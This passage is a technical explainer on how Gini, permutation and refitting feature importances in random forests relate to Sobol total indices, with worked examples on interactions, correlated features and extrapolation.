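Dividing these limits by Var(m(X)) gives the Sobol indices of m. The first-order and total indices are equal because there are no interactions. In this setting, all sufficiently deep trees give the same importances apart from random error, so averaging over a forest only reduces that error.

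Very deep trees cause a different problem. If each leaf contains a single row, the tree reproduces the training responses exactly, so the importances sum to all of Var(Y), including the noise. For example, if the features explain a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 3, three quarters of the total importance comes from noise. The Python library scikit-learn rescales the importances to sum to 1, so its output doesn't show the problem. Scornet warns against using fully grown trees for Gini importance, although forests often use deep trees because they predict well.

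### How interactions divide the credit

When features interact, two equally valid trees can give the same feature different importances. Scornet shows this with m = 4·X1·X2, the product model from the section on interactions, where both features are uniform between 0 and 1.

At the root, a cut at 1/2 on either feature splits the data into halves with average responses of 1/2 and 3/2. The overall average is 1, so the cut reduces the variance by 1/4. The two features are tied, so the algorithm can choose either.

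Suppose the tree splits first on X1 and then splits both halves on X2 at 1/2. In the lower half, where X1 is small, the averages on either side of the X2 split are 1/4 and 3/4, so the split reduces the variance by 1/16. In the upper half, the averages are 3/4 and 9/4, and the reduction is 9/16. Each half contains half the data, so the second level reduces the variance by (1/16 + 9/16)/2 = 5/16.

| Importance after two levels | X1 split first | X2 split first |
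|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| X2 | 5/16 | 1/4 |

Both trees end with the same four cells and make the same predictions. Even if all later splits are also the same, the importance of X1 differs between them by 1/16, about 8% of the variance of m. The sum of the importances converges to 7/9, the full variance, for both trees. Averaging over many randomised trees can even out the difference, so Scornet considers a forest necessary here, even when one tree would predict well enough.

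In this example, the second feature the tree splits on gets more credit than the first. A position near the top of a tree is therefore not a reliable sign of a feature's importance.

An exclusive-or response is a more extreme case. Suppose two independent yes-or-no features are each yes half the time, and the response is yes when exactly one of them is. The impurity at the root is 0.5. If the tree splits on either feature, half the responses on each side are still yes, so the impurity remains 0.5. Splitting on the other feature then removes all the impurity. The feature used first gets an importance of 0 and the other gets 0.5, although the response depends on both in the same way and both have a total index of 1.

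The algorithm chooses each split only by its immediate gain, so it does not favor X1 or X2 for the first split. In a finite sample, an irrelevant feature can easily have a slightly larger gain by chance, and the tree may split on several such features before it uses X1 or X2. If the settings require a minimum gain for every split, the tree may make no splits at all, and X1 and X2 then both score zero.

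### Random trees and Shapley effects

Totally randomised trees avoid this problem by choosing the feature for each split at random. Suppose all features are categorical, each split makes one branch per category, and the trees keep growing until they have used every feature. With unlimited data, a split on feature j reduces the variance by the amount that j explains beyond the features above it. Every order of the features is equally likely, so the average importance of j is its average contribution over all orders, which is its Shapley effect multiplied by Var(Y). Antonio Sutera and colleagues established a link of this kind between Gini importance and Shapley values in 2021.

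In the exclusive-or example, each feature gets an average importance of 0.25, half of the original impurity. Null features correlated with useful ones also get some credit, as they do from Shapley effects. An ordinary forest tends to split on features with large immediate gains earlier than a random order would, so its importances may differ from Shapley effects.

Unlike total indices, Gini importances count the interaction in the earlier example, X1 + X2·X3, only once. Each feature in that example has a total index of 0.5. Scornet proves that if two independent groups of features don't interact with each other, the summed Gini importances of each group converge to the variance of that group's part of m, provided that the trees eventually fit the function. X1 therefore gets half the summed Gini importance, while X2 and X3 share the other half, or a quarter each on average.

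Gini importance also doesn't show how much of a feature's importance comes from interactions. Chi therefore designed a model called Collaborative Trees, whose Gini importances separate into additive effects and interactions between pairs of features. Single trees are poor at fitting sums of many features, so the algorithm fits several trees to one another's errors and makes the splits nearest the roots first. In the reptile data described earlier, temperature had a strong additive effect on the sex ratio and interacted strongly with species.

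### Correlated features

The division of credit is even less certain when features are correlated. In an example from Scornet, the response is X1 + X2 + X3 plus noise, and each feature is uniform between 0 and 1. X3 is independent of the others. X1 and X2 are always either both below 1/2 or both above it but are otherwise unrelated, which gives them a correlation of 0.75.

Splitting X1 at 1/2 also separates the two halves of X2, so it reduces the variance by 0.25. Splitting X3 at 1/2 reduces it by 0.0625. Within each half, X1 and X2 are independent, and each accounts for a further 0.021. The importances therefore depend on whether the tree splits on X1 or X2 first.

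| Feature | X1 split first | X2 split first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.146 |
| X2 | 0.021 | 0.271 | 0.146 |
| X3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Only the sum of the importances of X1 and X2 is the same in both trees. It equals 0.292, the variance of X1 + X2. The two features have identical roles, but in the tree that starts with X1, X1 has 13 times the importance of X2.

If a tree splits on X1 first, the Gini importances of X1 and X2 match the numerators of Sobol indices. X1 gets all the variance it explains by itself, which is the numerator of its first-order index. X2 gets only the variance it adds once the other features are known, which is the numerator of its total index.

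Averaged over both trees, X1 and X2 score well above X3, although all three features have the same coefficient and variance. X3 would need a coefficient of more than 2 to be chosen for the first split. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) identifies the same preference for correlated features in tree building and treats it as a source of bias. It is a bias if importance should depend only on a feature's coefficient and its own variance. But X1 and X2 together explain more variance because of their correlation, so their higher scores are reasonable as shares of explained variance. If the correlation were negative, their importances would be lower.

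*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* compared several importance measures on a function of ten correlated features, five of which affected the response. When neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.8, the random forest's Gini importances matched the true total indices poorly. The mismatch must come partly from the definitions, because Gini importance divides shared information among correlated features, while the total index leaves it out.

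### Features with many distinct values

Gini importance also favours features that offer many possible cut points. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) showed this with simulated datasets of 120 rows and a yes-or-no response. One feature was continuous, and the other four had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times.

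In the first experiment, none of the five features was related to the response, so all should have scored the same. But the average Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and for the features with many categories.

In the second experiment, only the two-category feature affected the response, which was yes for 30% of rows in one category and 70% in the other. That feature's average Gini importance was still only slightly higher than when it had no effect, and the irrelevant features with many categories ranked above it.

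The tree-building algorithm keeps the best split for each feature, so a feature with more possible splits has more chances to look useful by luck. This is similar to running many statistical tests and reporting only the best result. A feature with two categories offers one possible split. Four unordered categories can form two groups in 7 ways, ten in 511 ways, and twenty in 524,287 ways. A continuous feature with 120 different values offers 119 cut points.

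The usual bootstrap adds to the bias. It draws rows with replacement, so some rows appear two or three times and others are missing. This exaggerates chance associations, especially for features with many categories.

The same bias can make predictions worse. In the second experiment, an ordinary forest misclassified about 40% of new cases. Forests that choose features by a significance test, which accounts for the number of categories, misclassified about 34% when they sampled rows without replacement. The lowest possible error rate was 30%.

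The bias doesn't always change the conclusions. Strobl and colleagues also reanalysed 876 sites in plant RNA, using 43 features to predict which sites the plant edits. Their permutation importances largely agreed with an earlier analysis based on Gini importance.

### Corrections

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, explain why deep trees make the bias worse. A split never increases the average impurity of the training rows, so every extra split on an irrelevant feature either raises its importance or leaves it unchanged. They prove that the expected total importance of all irrelevant features is at most a constant times

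(depth of the tree × log(number of rows × number of features)) / minimum leaf size.

This assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of one another and of the relevant ones. Doubling the minimum leaf size roughly halves the total importance of the irrelevant features. Li and colleagues expect this total to be very small if each leaf has more than about √n rows, where n is the number of rows in the dataset (100 per leaf for 10,000 rows). Larger leaves also lower the importance of relevant features, but much more slowly.

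They also propose a correction that works with deep trees, based on a different formula for Gini importance. Each row follows a path through the tree, and at every split on feature j along that path, the average response changes between the node and the branch the row enters. The row's score for feature j is the sum of these changes. When variance is the impurity, the feature's Gini importance is exactly the average of score times response over the training rows.

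The formula uses the same responses to determine the scores and to test them. Suppose half the responses in a node are yes, and a split on an irrelevant feature happens to create two equal-sized branches with 60% and 40% yes. The scores are +0.1 in the first branch and −0.1 in the second. The average of score times response is (0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4)/2 = 0.01, so the feature appears to matter. In new data, both branches would have about 50% yes, so the average would be close to zero.

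Each bootstrap sample in a random forest leaves out about 37% of the rows, which can serve as new data. Li and colleagues calculate the average on these out-of-bag rows instead. On simulated and genomic data, the corrected measure often distinguished relevant from irrelevant features better than the importance measures in several popular packages. It improved AUC, a score for how well a ranking separates the two groups, by 5–10%. In *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, Zhou and Hooker (2019) also use held-out data, but they recalculate the decrease in impurity at each node.

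Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Marco Sandri and Paola Zuccolotto add artificial features that are unrelated to the response. Any importance these features receive must be due to chance, so it indicates how much to subtract from the importance of the real features. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a version that is almost as fast as ordinary Gini importance and removes the bias towards features with many categories.

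These corrections deal with chance associations in the training data. They don't determine how correlated or interacting features should share credit, since two valid trees can divide it differently even with unlimited data.

### Tree importances as a substitute for total indices

Some of these problems are less serious for computer simulations, whose inputs are usually independent and whose outputs often contain no noise. *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, 2018) tested whether Gini importances could replace total indices for such simulations, with far fewer runs than usual.

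One study used a model of the 2009 swine flu epidemic, a model of climate and the economy, and the Ishigami function. For each, it trained random forests and Extra-Trees, a variant that also randomises the cut points. It compared both with the Morris method, a less computationally intensive form of sensitivity analysis that moves one input at a time and averages the size of the changes in the output.

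Gini importances and total indices have different units, so Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel divided each set of scores by its largest value. The errors below are typical differences between the rescaled importances and the rescaled total indices.

| | Ishigami function | Flu model | Climate and economy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 3 | 19 | 31 |
| Runs for the Sobol indices | 15,000 | 800,000 | 9.2 million |
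| Runs for the tree methods | 5,000 | 150,000 | 288,000 |
| Error of Extra-Trees | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Error of random forests | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.094 |
| Error of the Morris method | 0.250 | 0.081 | 0.149 |

Extra-Trees had the smallest error for all three models. For the two larger models, the Extra-Trees rankings became stable with less than 10% of the runs used for the Sobol indices. Running and analysing the climate and economy model took about 140 seconds with Extra-Trees and about 5,400 seconds with the Sobol indices. The time saved would matter more for a slow simulator.

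The tree methods can also reuse runs from an earlier study, because they don't need the swapped columns of the standard Sobol design. They accept categorical inputs too, such as switches between versions of a model.

The results depend on the settings. In the flu model, fully grown trees performed much worse when their features were chosen completely at random. Trees that were too small underestimated the importance of the weaker inputs, which could lead an analyst to discard one that matters. Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel suggest considering about a third of the inputs at each split. They recommend fully grown trees for about 1,000 runs and, for larger samples, a minimum leaf size that grows with the square root of the number of runs. Fully grown trees are less of a concern here than in Scornet's analysis because the simulator's output has no noise for them to fit.

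Gini importance closely matches the total indices in these three models, but it may not in others. In X1 + X2·X3, the total indices are equal, but X1 gets twice the average Gini importance of X2 or X3. Even when the ranking is right, the Gini scores show only the relative importance of the inputs. An analyst still has to estimate the total index to know how much variance would remain after learning all the inputs but one.

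## What does permutation importance measure?

Permutation importance measures how much a model's prediction error rises when one feature's column is shuffled. Shuffling keeps the feature's values but moves them to other rows, so the feature no longer carries information about the response in its row. If the model relied on that information, its error goes up. Leo Breiman proposed the measure in 2001, in the paper that introduced random forests, but it works for any predictive model.

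With squared error, the score of feature j is

permutation importance = E[(Y − f(X′j, X-j))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²],

where X′j is a fresh draw from the overall distribution of feature j, independent of the response and of the other features. Shuffling is a cheap way to get such draws from a fixed table.

### Twice the total index

Suppose f has learned the regression function m exactly, and the response is m(X) plus independent noise. Before shuffling, the error is the variance of the noise. After shuffling, it is the same variance plus the average squared change in the prediction. The noise cancels, which leaves

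E[(m(X) − m(X′j, X-j))²].

The same squared difference appears in Jansen's formula for the total index, with shuffling in place of the column swap. If the features are independent, its average is therefore twice the numerator of the total index:

permutation importance = 2·E[Var(m(X)|X-j)].

Dividing by 2·Var(m(X)) gives Tj. Bénard and colleagues credit the link to Baptiste Gregorutti's doctoral thesis of 2015.

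For example, suppose a model computes X1 + X2·X3, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Shuffling X1 changes the prediction by X1′ − X1, where X1′ is the shuffled value, and the square of this change averages 2. Shuffling X2 changes the prediction by (X2′ − X2)·X3, whose square averages 2 × 1 = 2, and the same holds for X3. All three features therefore score 2, which is twice the total index (0.5) multiplied by the variance of the prediction (2). Permutation importance, like the total index but unlike Gini importance, counts an interaction in full for every feature involved.

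### When the model is wrong

The equality holds only if the fitted model is accurate. For example, suppose m and the fitted model are both linear, with coefficients β and b for some feature, and the features are independent with variance 1. On new data, the feature's permutation importance is 2bβ. Twice the numerator of its total index is 2b² for the fitted model and 2β² for m, so the three numbers agree only if b = β.

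If the feature has no effect on the response, β is zero and so is the feature's permutation importance, however heavily the model uses the feature. The model's use of the feature only adds error, and shuffling replaces that error with another of the same size. A Sobol index of f would still be large if the feature moves the predictions a lot, because the index doesn't depend on whether the predictions are accurate.

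Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, on a least-squares model's own training rows, a feature with coefficient b has a permutation importance of 2b² times its variance, on average over shuffles. That is positive for any feature the model uses, including one it picked up by chance, which is a good reason to calculate the score on held-out rows.

### When the table holds every case

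The equality can hold exactly, without relying on large samples, in one unusual setting called multiverse analysis. Researchers repeat the same data analysis under every combination of defensible choices, such as how to fill in missing values or which outliers to exclude, and see how much the result varies. Some then fit a surrogate model that predicts the result from the choices and use its feature importances to find which choices matter.

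*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the surrogate reproduces every result exactly, its expected permutation importance is twice the numerator of the total index. The table contains every combination once, so the choices are independent by design, and every shuffled row is a case that the surrogate has fitted.

Their own method, DECIDE, does without the surrogate. For each choice, it holds all the others fixed, takes the variance of the results over the available options, and averages these variances over all settings of the other choices. That average is the numerator of the total index. (An analyst can also replace the variance and the average, for example with the range and the maximum, to find choices that matter only in rare cases.)

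A made-up multiverse of eight analyses, formed by three yes-or-no choices, illustrates the effect of an imperfect surrogate. Choices 1 and 2 matter only through their interaction, and switching either one always moves the result by 5 percentage points. Switching choice 3 always moves the result by 4 percentage points.

| Choice | Twice the numerator of the total index | Permutation importance in a default forest |
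|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.00054 |
| 2 | 0.00125 | 0.00053 |
| 3 | 0.00080 | 0.00073 |

The forest wrongly ranks choice 3 first. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample that omits some of the eight analyses, and its predictions for the omitted ones tend towards the overall average, which removes much of the interaction. A forest whose trees all use the full table and consider every choice at each split ranks the choices correctly, but it only reproduces what DECIDE calculates directly.

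### Three versions in random-forest software

For random forests, "permutation importance" refers to several measures. Bénard and colleagues read the code of four packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three definitions.

| Version | Whose error? | On which rows? | Software | Limit with independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train/Test | The whole forest's | A separate test set | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC | Twice the numerator of the total index |
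| Breiman–Cutler | Each tree's, then averaged | The rows left out of that tree's sample | randomForest, ranger, randomForestSRC | Twice the numerator |
| Ishwaran–Kogalur | The whole forest's | For each row, only trees that did not train on it | randomForestSRC | The numerator itself |

The factor of two disappears in the Ishwaran–Kogalur version because it shuffles feature j separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before comparing them with the response. With many trees, this amounts to averaging over many draws of feature j. m(X) is then compared with an average instead of with a second random draw, so the score includes the variance only once. In X1 + X2·X3, each feature would score 1 instead of 2.

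The randomForest package also divides the score by the standard deviation of the error differences. Bénard and colleagues call this questionable because an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation close to zero, which can make the ratio high.

They prefer the two versions that use left-out rows, because a separate test set leaves less data for training. If the features are independent, the choice of version has little effect on the ranking. If the features are correlated, the versions converge to quantities that differ by more than a factor of two and can rank features differently.

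### What correlation adds to the score

Correlation breaks the equality with the total index because X′j no longer has the distribution that feature j has when the other features are fixed. Given X-j, the predictions m(X) and m(X′j, X-j) are still independent, but they have different means and different variances. The squared difference of two independent quantities averages the sum of their variances plus the squared gap between their means. Averaging over X-j then gives the limit of the Train/Test and Breiman–Cutler versions:

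E[Var(m(X)|X-j)] + E[Var(m(X′j, X-j)|X-j)] + E[(E[m(X)|X-j] − E[m(X′j, X-j)|X-j])²].

The three terms are the numerator of the total index, the numerator of the marginal total index, and what we can call the shift term. The Ishwaran–Kogalur limit lacks the second. The shift term measures how far shuffling a feature moves the average prediction when the other features stay fixed. It is zero when the features are independent and grows with dependence. Bénard and colleagues see no way to interpret it as importance.

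In the earlier example, where m = X1 + X2 and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the first two terms are 0.19 and 1. Shuffling moves the mean of X1 given X2 from 0.9·X2 to 0, which makes the shift term 0.81. The score is therefore 0.19 + 1 + 0.81 = 2, more than ten times the 0.19 that goes into the total index.

The permutation importance would also be 2 at any other correlation r, because the terms 1 − r², 1 and r² always sum to 2. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove that for any additive regression function, each feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its own term, whatever the correlations. The shift term adds back exactly what correlation removes from the total index. For additive functions, permutation importance is therefore twice the numerator of the marginal total index, and Bénard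 and colleagues consider it quite suitable for listing every influential feature.

The same paper helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether correlation raises or lowers the score. Suppose two normal features each have a correlation of 0.6 with a response of variance 1. If the features are independent of each other, each scores 0.72. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, each scores only 0.20. That is lower than the 0.32 scored by an independent feature whose correlation with the response is just 0.4. The score drops because the coefficients have to shrink from 0.6 to 0.32 to keep each feature's correlation with the response at 0.6. A researcher who holds the coefficients constant instead will see no change, at least in theory.

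### An example with interactions

The balance no longer holds when correlated features interact. Bénard and colleagues show this with five normal features of mean 0 and variance 1, where m = 1.5·X1·X2 when X3 is positive and m = X4·X5 when X3 is negative. The correlation is 0.9 between X1 and X2 and 0.6 between X4 and X5, and noise makes up 10% of the response's variance.

The table gives the Breiman–Cutler version, divided by 2·Var(Y) so that it would equal the total index if the features were independent. The estimates come from forests of 300 trees trained on 3,000 rows.

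| Feature | Total index | Permutation importance: limit | Part of the limit due to the shift term | Permutation importance: forest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0% | 0.37 |
| X4 and X5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 40% | 0.10 and 0.09 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 67% | 0.24 |

The total indices put X3 first and X1 and X2 last, since anyone who knows X2 can guess X1 well. The permutation limit puts X1 and X2 first, at about nine times their total index, and two thirds of that comes from the shift term. For a known X2, the product 1.5·X1·X2 averages 1.35·X2² in the real data and zero after shuffling. The term reflects the distance between the real population and an artificial one in which X1 and X2 are unrelated. (The Ishwaran–Kogalur limits rank the features in the same order. The formulas give 0.93 for X1 and X2 and 0.27 for X4 and X5, although the published table prints 1.0 and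 0.37.)

For a pair like X4 and X5 with correlation r, the numerator of the total index is (1 − r²)/2 and the permutation limit is 1 + r², so as the features become more redundant, the numerator falls and the permutation limit rises. This is a problem for people who select features by repeatedly dropping the one with the lowest score. Given two pairs that differ only in their correlation, they should drop a feature from the more correlated pair, but permutation importance gives lower scores to the less correlated pair.

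The forest's own scores for X1 and X2 are both 0.24, far below the limit of 0.64, so X3 ranks first again. Part of the shortfall affects every feature, because the forest explains only 82% of the variance. Bénard and colleagues attribute the rest to shuffled rows that fall where the forest has no training data.

### Predictions for rows that never occur

The limits above assume that the model is accurate everywhere, including at combinations of feature values that occur only after shuffling. Hooker and Mentch argue that flexible models predict poorly at those combinations.

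They illustrate the problem with two features, x1 and x2, and a response equal to x1 plus a little noise, so x2 is irrelevant. Both features are uniform between 0 and 1, transformed from normal variables with a correlation of 0.9. x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.5 in fewer than 0.3% of rows, but shuffling either feature raises this to 25%.

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 such rows. Near the data, the predictions depended almost only on x1, as they should. Away from the data, they also depended on x2. For a row with a high x1 and a low x2, a tree bases its prediction on the training rows in the same leaf. In some trees these come from the corner where both features are high, and in others from the corner where both are low. Shuffling x2 therefore changes the predictions, so x2 gets a positive score even though it is irrelevant. Neural networks' predictions varied much more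 between training runs in the empty regions, which also inflates the score.

Hooker and Mentch ran a larger experiment with ten features and a linear response. Features x1 to x5 had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows and averaged the rankings over 50 repetitions. With independent features, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three kinds of model. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above x3, x4 and x5 for the forests and neural networks, and frequently above the feature with coefficient 1.2. The rankings for the linear models were still correct, so the error requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to go wrong where it has no data.

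Extrapolation can also push scores down, as it apparently did in the five-feature example. When X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, they have opposite signs in only one row in seven, and their values in those rows tend to be small. Shuffling raises that share to half. The function m would then return large negative products, but the training data contained hardly any, so the forest probably does not predict them and its predictions change less than they should.

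Shuffling a feature can create implausible combinations of values, and how much this distorts the importance score depends on the model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms to a well-known dataset of 506 Boston house values. The model explained 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is 84. When shuffling was restricted to plausible combinations, the increase was 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, presumably because it averages training responses and so cannot predict a value outside their range.

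### Conditional permutation and refitting

One way to address these problems is conditional permutation importance, which Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed in 2008. It redraws feature j from its distribution given the other features, so a large flat gets a new number of rooms that is plausible for its size. The new rows look like real ones, so the model does not have to extrapolate.

This also changes what the score measures. Given X-j, the old and new predictions are two independent draws from the same distribution, so the shift term vanishes. The score's limit is then twice the numerator of the total index, however strongly the features depend on one another. In the example m = X1 + X2 with correlation 0.9, each feature scores 0.38 instead of 2.

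Refitting importance is the rise in error after retraining the model without the feature. Its limit is the numerator of the total index itself, which is 0.19 in the same example. Apart from the factor of two, conditional permutation and refitting estimate the same quantity. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to the common advice not to compare them, which is based on the fact that only refitting involves a second model.

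Hooker and Mentch compared several such alternatives in their ten-feature experiment, and all of them gave the same ranking. They also tried one on real data, using a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature was important according to ordinary permutation importance, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on data with the temperature column shuffled. We would expect this if other features, such as the season, carry much of the same information.

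Each of these alternatives requires either another predictive model or a model of how the features depend on one another. The choice of dependence model can change the scores substantially. In the Boston data, a different way of generating plausible values changed the zoning feature's score from 0.72 to 54.

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature experiment with known true values. For x1, twice the numerator of the total index is 0.1667 when all features are independent and 0.0332 when x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. With restricted shuffling, the linear models and neural networks gave values close to 0.0332, while forests varied more. With ordinary shuffling, the linear models and neural networks stayed near 0.1667, which Borgonovo and colleagues count as a failure.

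This seems unfair to the linear model, which had learned the function almost perfectly, because a correct linear function extrapolates correctly. Its score of 0.1667 is twice the variance of x1, exactly what ordinary permutation importance should be for an additive function, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of measure. For forests, both extrapolation errors and the choice of measure are problems. Conditional permutation removes the extrapolation but also changes the measure, so it doesn't suit anyone who wants a correlated feature to keep its full score.

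### What does a score of zero show?

Researchers also disagree about what we can conclude when a feature scores zero. Fiona Ewald and colleagues argued in 2024 that permutation importance is suited only to measuring marginal importance, meaning whether a feature on its own is related to the response. This view is natural because shuffling a feature ignores the values of the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that we can instead conclude from a zero that the feature is null, meaning it adds nothing once the other features are known.

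For an accurate model and squared error, the three-term limit supports the claim by Reyero Lobo and colleagues. Shuffling feature j changes nothing if m does not depend on it, so every term is zero. If m depends on feature j, the total index is positive, and the score is also positive because no term can be negative.

Two earlier examples show that permutation importance does not measure a feature's marginal association with the response. When m = X1 and X2 is a null feature whose correlation with X1 is 0.6, X2 explains 36% of the variance by itself, but its permutation importance is zero. In the exclusive-or example, neither feature is related to the response by itself, yet shuffling either one flips half the predictions and raises the squared error by 0.5.

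A feature can score zero and still affect the response, because squared error captures only effects on the average response. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, the response is normal with mean X1 and variance X2, and the two features are independent. The regression function is X1, so X2 scores zero even though it determines the spread of the responses.

It is less clear whether a fitted model behaves like m. Reyero Lobo and colleagues believe that training filters out null features, so the model relies mainly on informative ones, and they report supporting experiments with boosted trees, forests and neural networks. But the forests in Hooker and Mentch's example used an irrelevant feature when they extrapolated.

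An experiment by Bénard and colleagues is even less encouraging. They generated 1,000 rows with 200 features in five independent groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two features in a group. The response depended on one feature per group, and X1's coefficient was twice that of each of the other four. The regression function is additive, so in theory all 195 null features should score zero. The Breiman–Cutler version never ranked the five relevant features as the top five. In the ranking they print, X1 comes first, followed by seven null features from its own group. The Ishwaran–Kogalur version ranked the five relevant features as the top five in a third of the runs.

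Reyero Lobo and colleagues are therefore right about what permutation importance estimates. But if a feature is strongly correlated with one that matters, a positive score from a forest is weak evidence that the feature itself matters.

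## How can the total index be estimated from a fixed dataset?

In machine learning, an analyst usually has one table of data with correlated columns and cannot create new cases. For example, a hospital cannot request a patient who matches another in age, weight and blood pressure but has a different cholesterol level. The column-swapping design needs such pairs, but they are rare in real data. Creating them by swapping correlated columns produces rows that do not follow the joint distribution of the real data.

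Refitting and conditional permutation, described in the last section as alternatives to ordinary permutation, can estimate the total index from a fixed dataset. A third method can too, but it works only for random forests.

### The model or the world?

We first have to decide whether the index should describe the fitted model or the true function. If the true function is again m = X1 + X2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs and no noise, a training procedure that prefers few features might return f = 1.9·X1, which explains 95% of the response's variance. The total indices of f are 0.19 for X1 and 0 for X2, while those of m are 0.05 for both.

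Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, distinguish a feature's importance to a fixed algorithm from its intrinsic importance, which depends only on the population. They prefer intrinsic importance because a valuable feature can look unimportant when an algorithm hardly uses it, as f hardly uses X2 here. Reyero Lobo and colleagues share this preference, so they treat the fitted model as an estimate of m and count its flaws as estimation error.

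Christoph Molnar, who wrote a widely used textbook on interpretable machine learning, objects that importance computed by retraining describes how a learning procedure reacts to a missing feature rather than the model at hand. Reyero Lobo and colleagues concede that this objection is well founded in practice. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends studying the data-generating process first and the black box second, since a gap between the two explanations may be informative. It does not fully accept that the explanation of the process is the ground truth for the explanation of the black box.

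A bank that uses f to refuse loans should report the indices of f, because X2 never affects its decisions. These indices are also easier to estimate, since f can be queried without noise. A researcher studying a disease needs the indices of m, and can trust them only if the fitted model predicts well. The estimators below estimate the indices of m.

### One quantity, several formulas

Let m-j(X-j) = E[Y|X-j] be the best prediction of Y without feature j. It equals E[m(X)|X-j], the average of m over the distribution of feature j given the other features. Let X̃j be a fresh draw from that distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues collect several expressions for the numerator of the total index. The last column of the table gives their values for m = X1 + X2, with correlation 0.9 between the features and added noise of variance 1.

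| Form | Formula | Value for X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover variance | E[Var(m(X)\|X-j)] | 0.19 |
| Loss after refitting | E[(Y − m-j(X-j))²] − E[(Y − m(X))²] | 1.19 − 1 |
| Loss after averaging the feature out | E[(Y − E[m(X)\|X-j])²] − E[(Y − m(X))²] | 1.19 − 1 |
| Half the loss after conditional resampling | ½·(E[(Y − m(X̃j, X-j))²] − E[(Y − m(X))²]) | ½·(1.38 − 1) |
| Loss of R² | Var(Y)·(R² − R² without feature j) | 4.8·(0.792 − 0.752) |

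(Their theorem prints the first form with Y in place of m(X), which would add the variance of the noise. Their proof uses m(X).)

To get from the refitting form to the leftover variance, write the error of the smaller model as

Y − m-j = (Y − m) + (m − m-j)

and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because once X is known, m − m-j is a constant and Y − m averages to zero. The first square is the error of the full model, which the formula subtracts. That leaves E[(m − m-j)²]. Since m-j is the average of m given X-j, this is the average squared distance of m from its conditional mean, which is E[Var(m(X)|X-j)].

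The resampling form follows in the same way. Suppose we draw feature j afresh K times and average the K predictions. The cross term vanishes again, because the draws ignore Y, and what remains is the squared gap between m(X) and the average. Given X-j, both have mean m-j. The variance of m(X) is Var(m(X)|X-j), and that of the average is K times smaller, so the gap is

(1 + 1/K)·E[Var(m(X)|X-j)].

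A single draw gives twice the leftover variance, so the formula in the table divides by two. As the number of draws K grows, this factor of two falls toward 1, and the formula approaches the one that averages the feature out.

Verdinelli and Wasserman give the R² form in *Feature Importance* (2023). It is probably the easiest to explain, because dividing it by Var(Y) gives the drop in the share of variance that the features can explain. The loss-based forms also extend to classifiers. With cross-entropy, the increase in loss after refitting without feature j is the information that j adds about the class beyond the other features.

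All these equalities hold for m, which nobody has. Once we substitute fitted models, the formulas give different numbers, with different errors and costs.

### Refitting

Refitting importance, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, needs only standard software.

1. Split the rows into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a model on all the features.
3. Train it again without feature j, repeating any tuning.
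4. Subtract the full model's test error from the smaller model's, and divide by Var(Y).

(The order matters. The documentation of the software library HiDimStat, *Total Sobol Index*, prints the two losses the other way round, which would make useful features score below zero.)

This method requires one extra training run per feature. For random forests, Bénard and colleagues calculate that the total time grows with the square of the number of features, since each extra feature adds another forest and makes every forest slower to train.

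Williamson and colleagues prove that in large samples this simple difference is as precise as any estimator can be, without the corrections that such estimates often need. This is because m has the smallest possible squared error, so a small mistake in the fitted function raises the error only by the square of the mistake. If the mistake shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of rows, its square shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which sampling noise falls. Then only the sampling noise matters in large samples, and its distribution is known.

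Flexible models may not learn that fast. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, point out that the error of large neural networks typically shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, halving an error that shrank even at that rate would take about four million times as many rows. Data with a simpler hidden structure may be kinder, but they doubt that it closes the gap. They conclude that the error in refitting importance is mostly

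(excess error of the smaller model) − (excess error of the full model),

where excess error is how much worse a model predicts than the best possible one.

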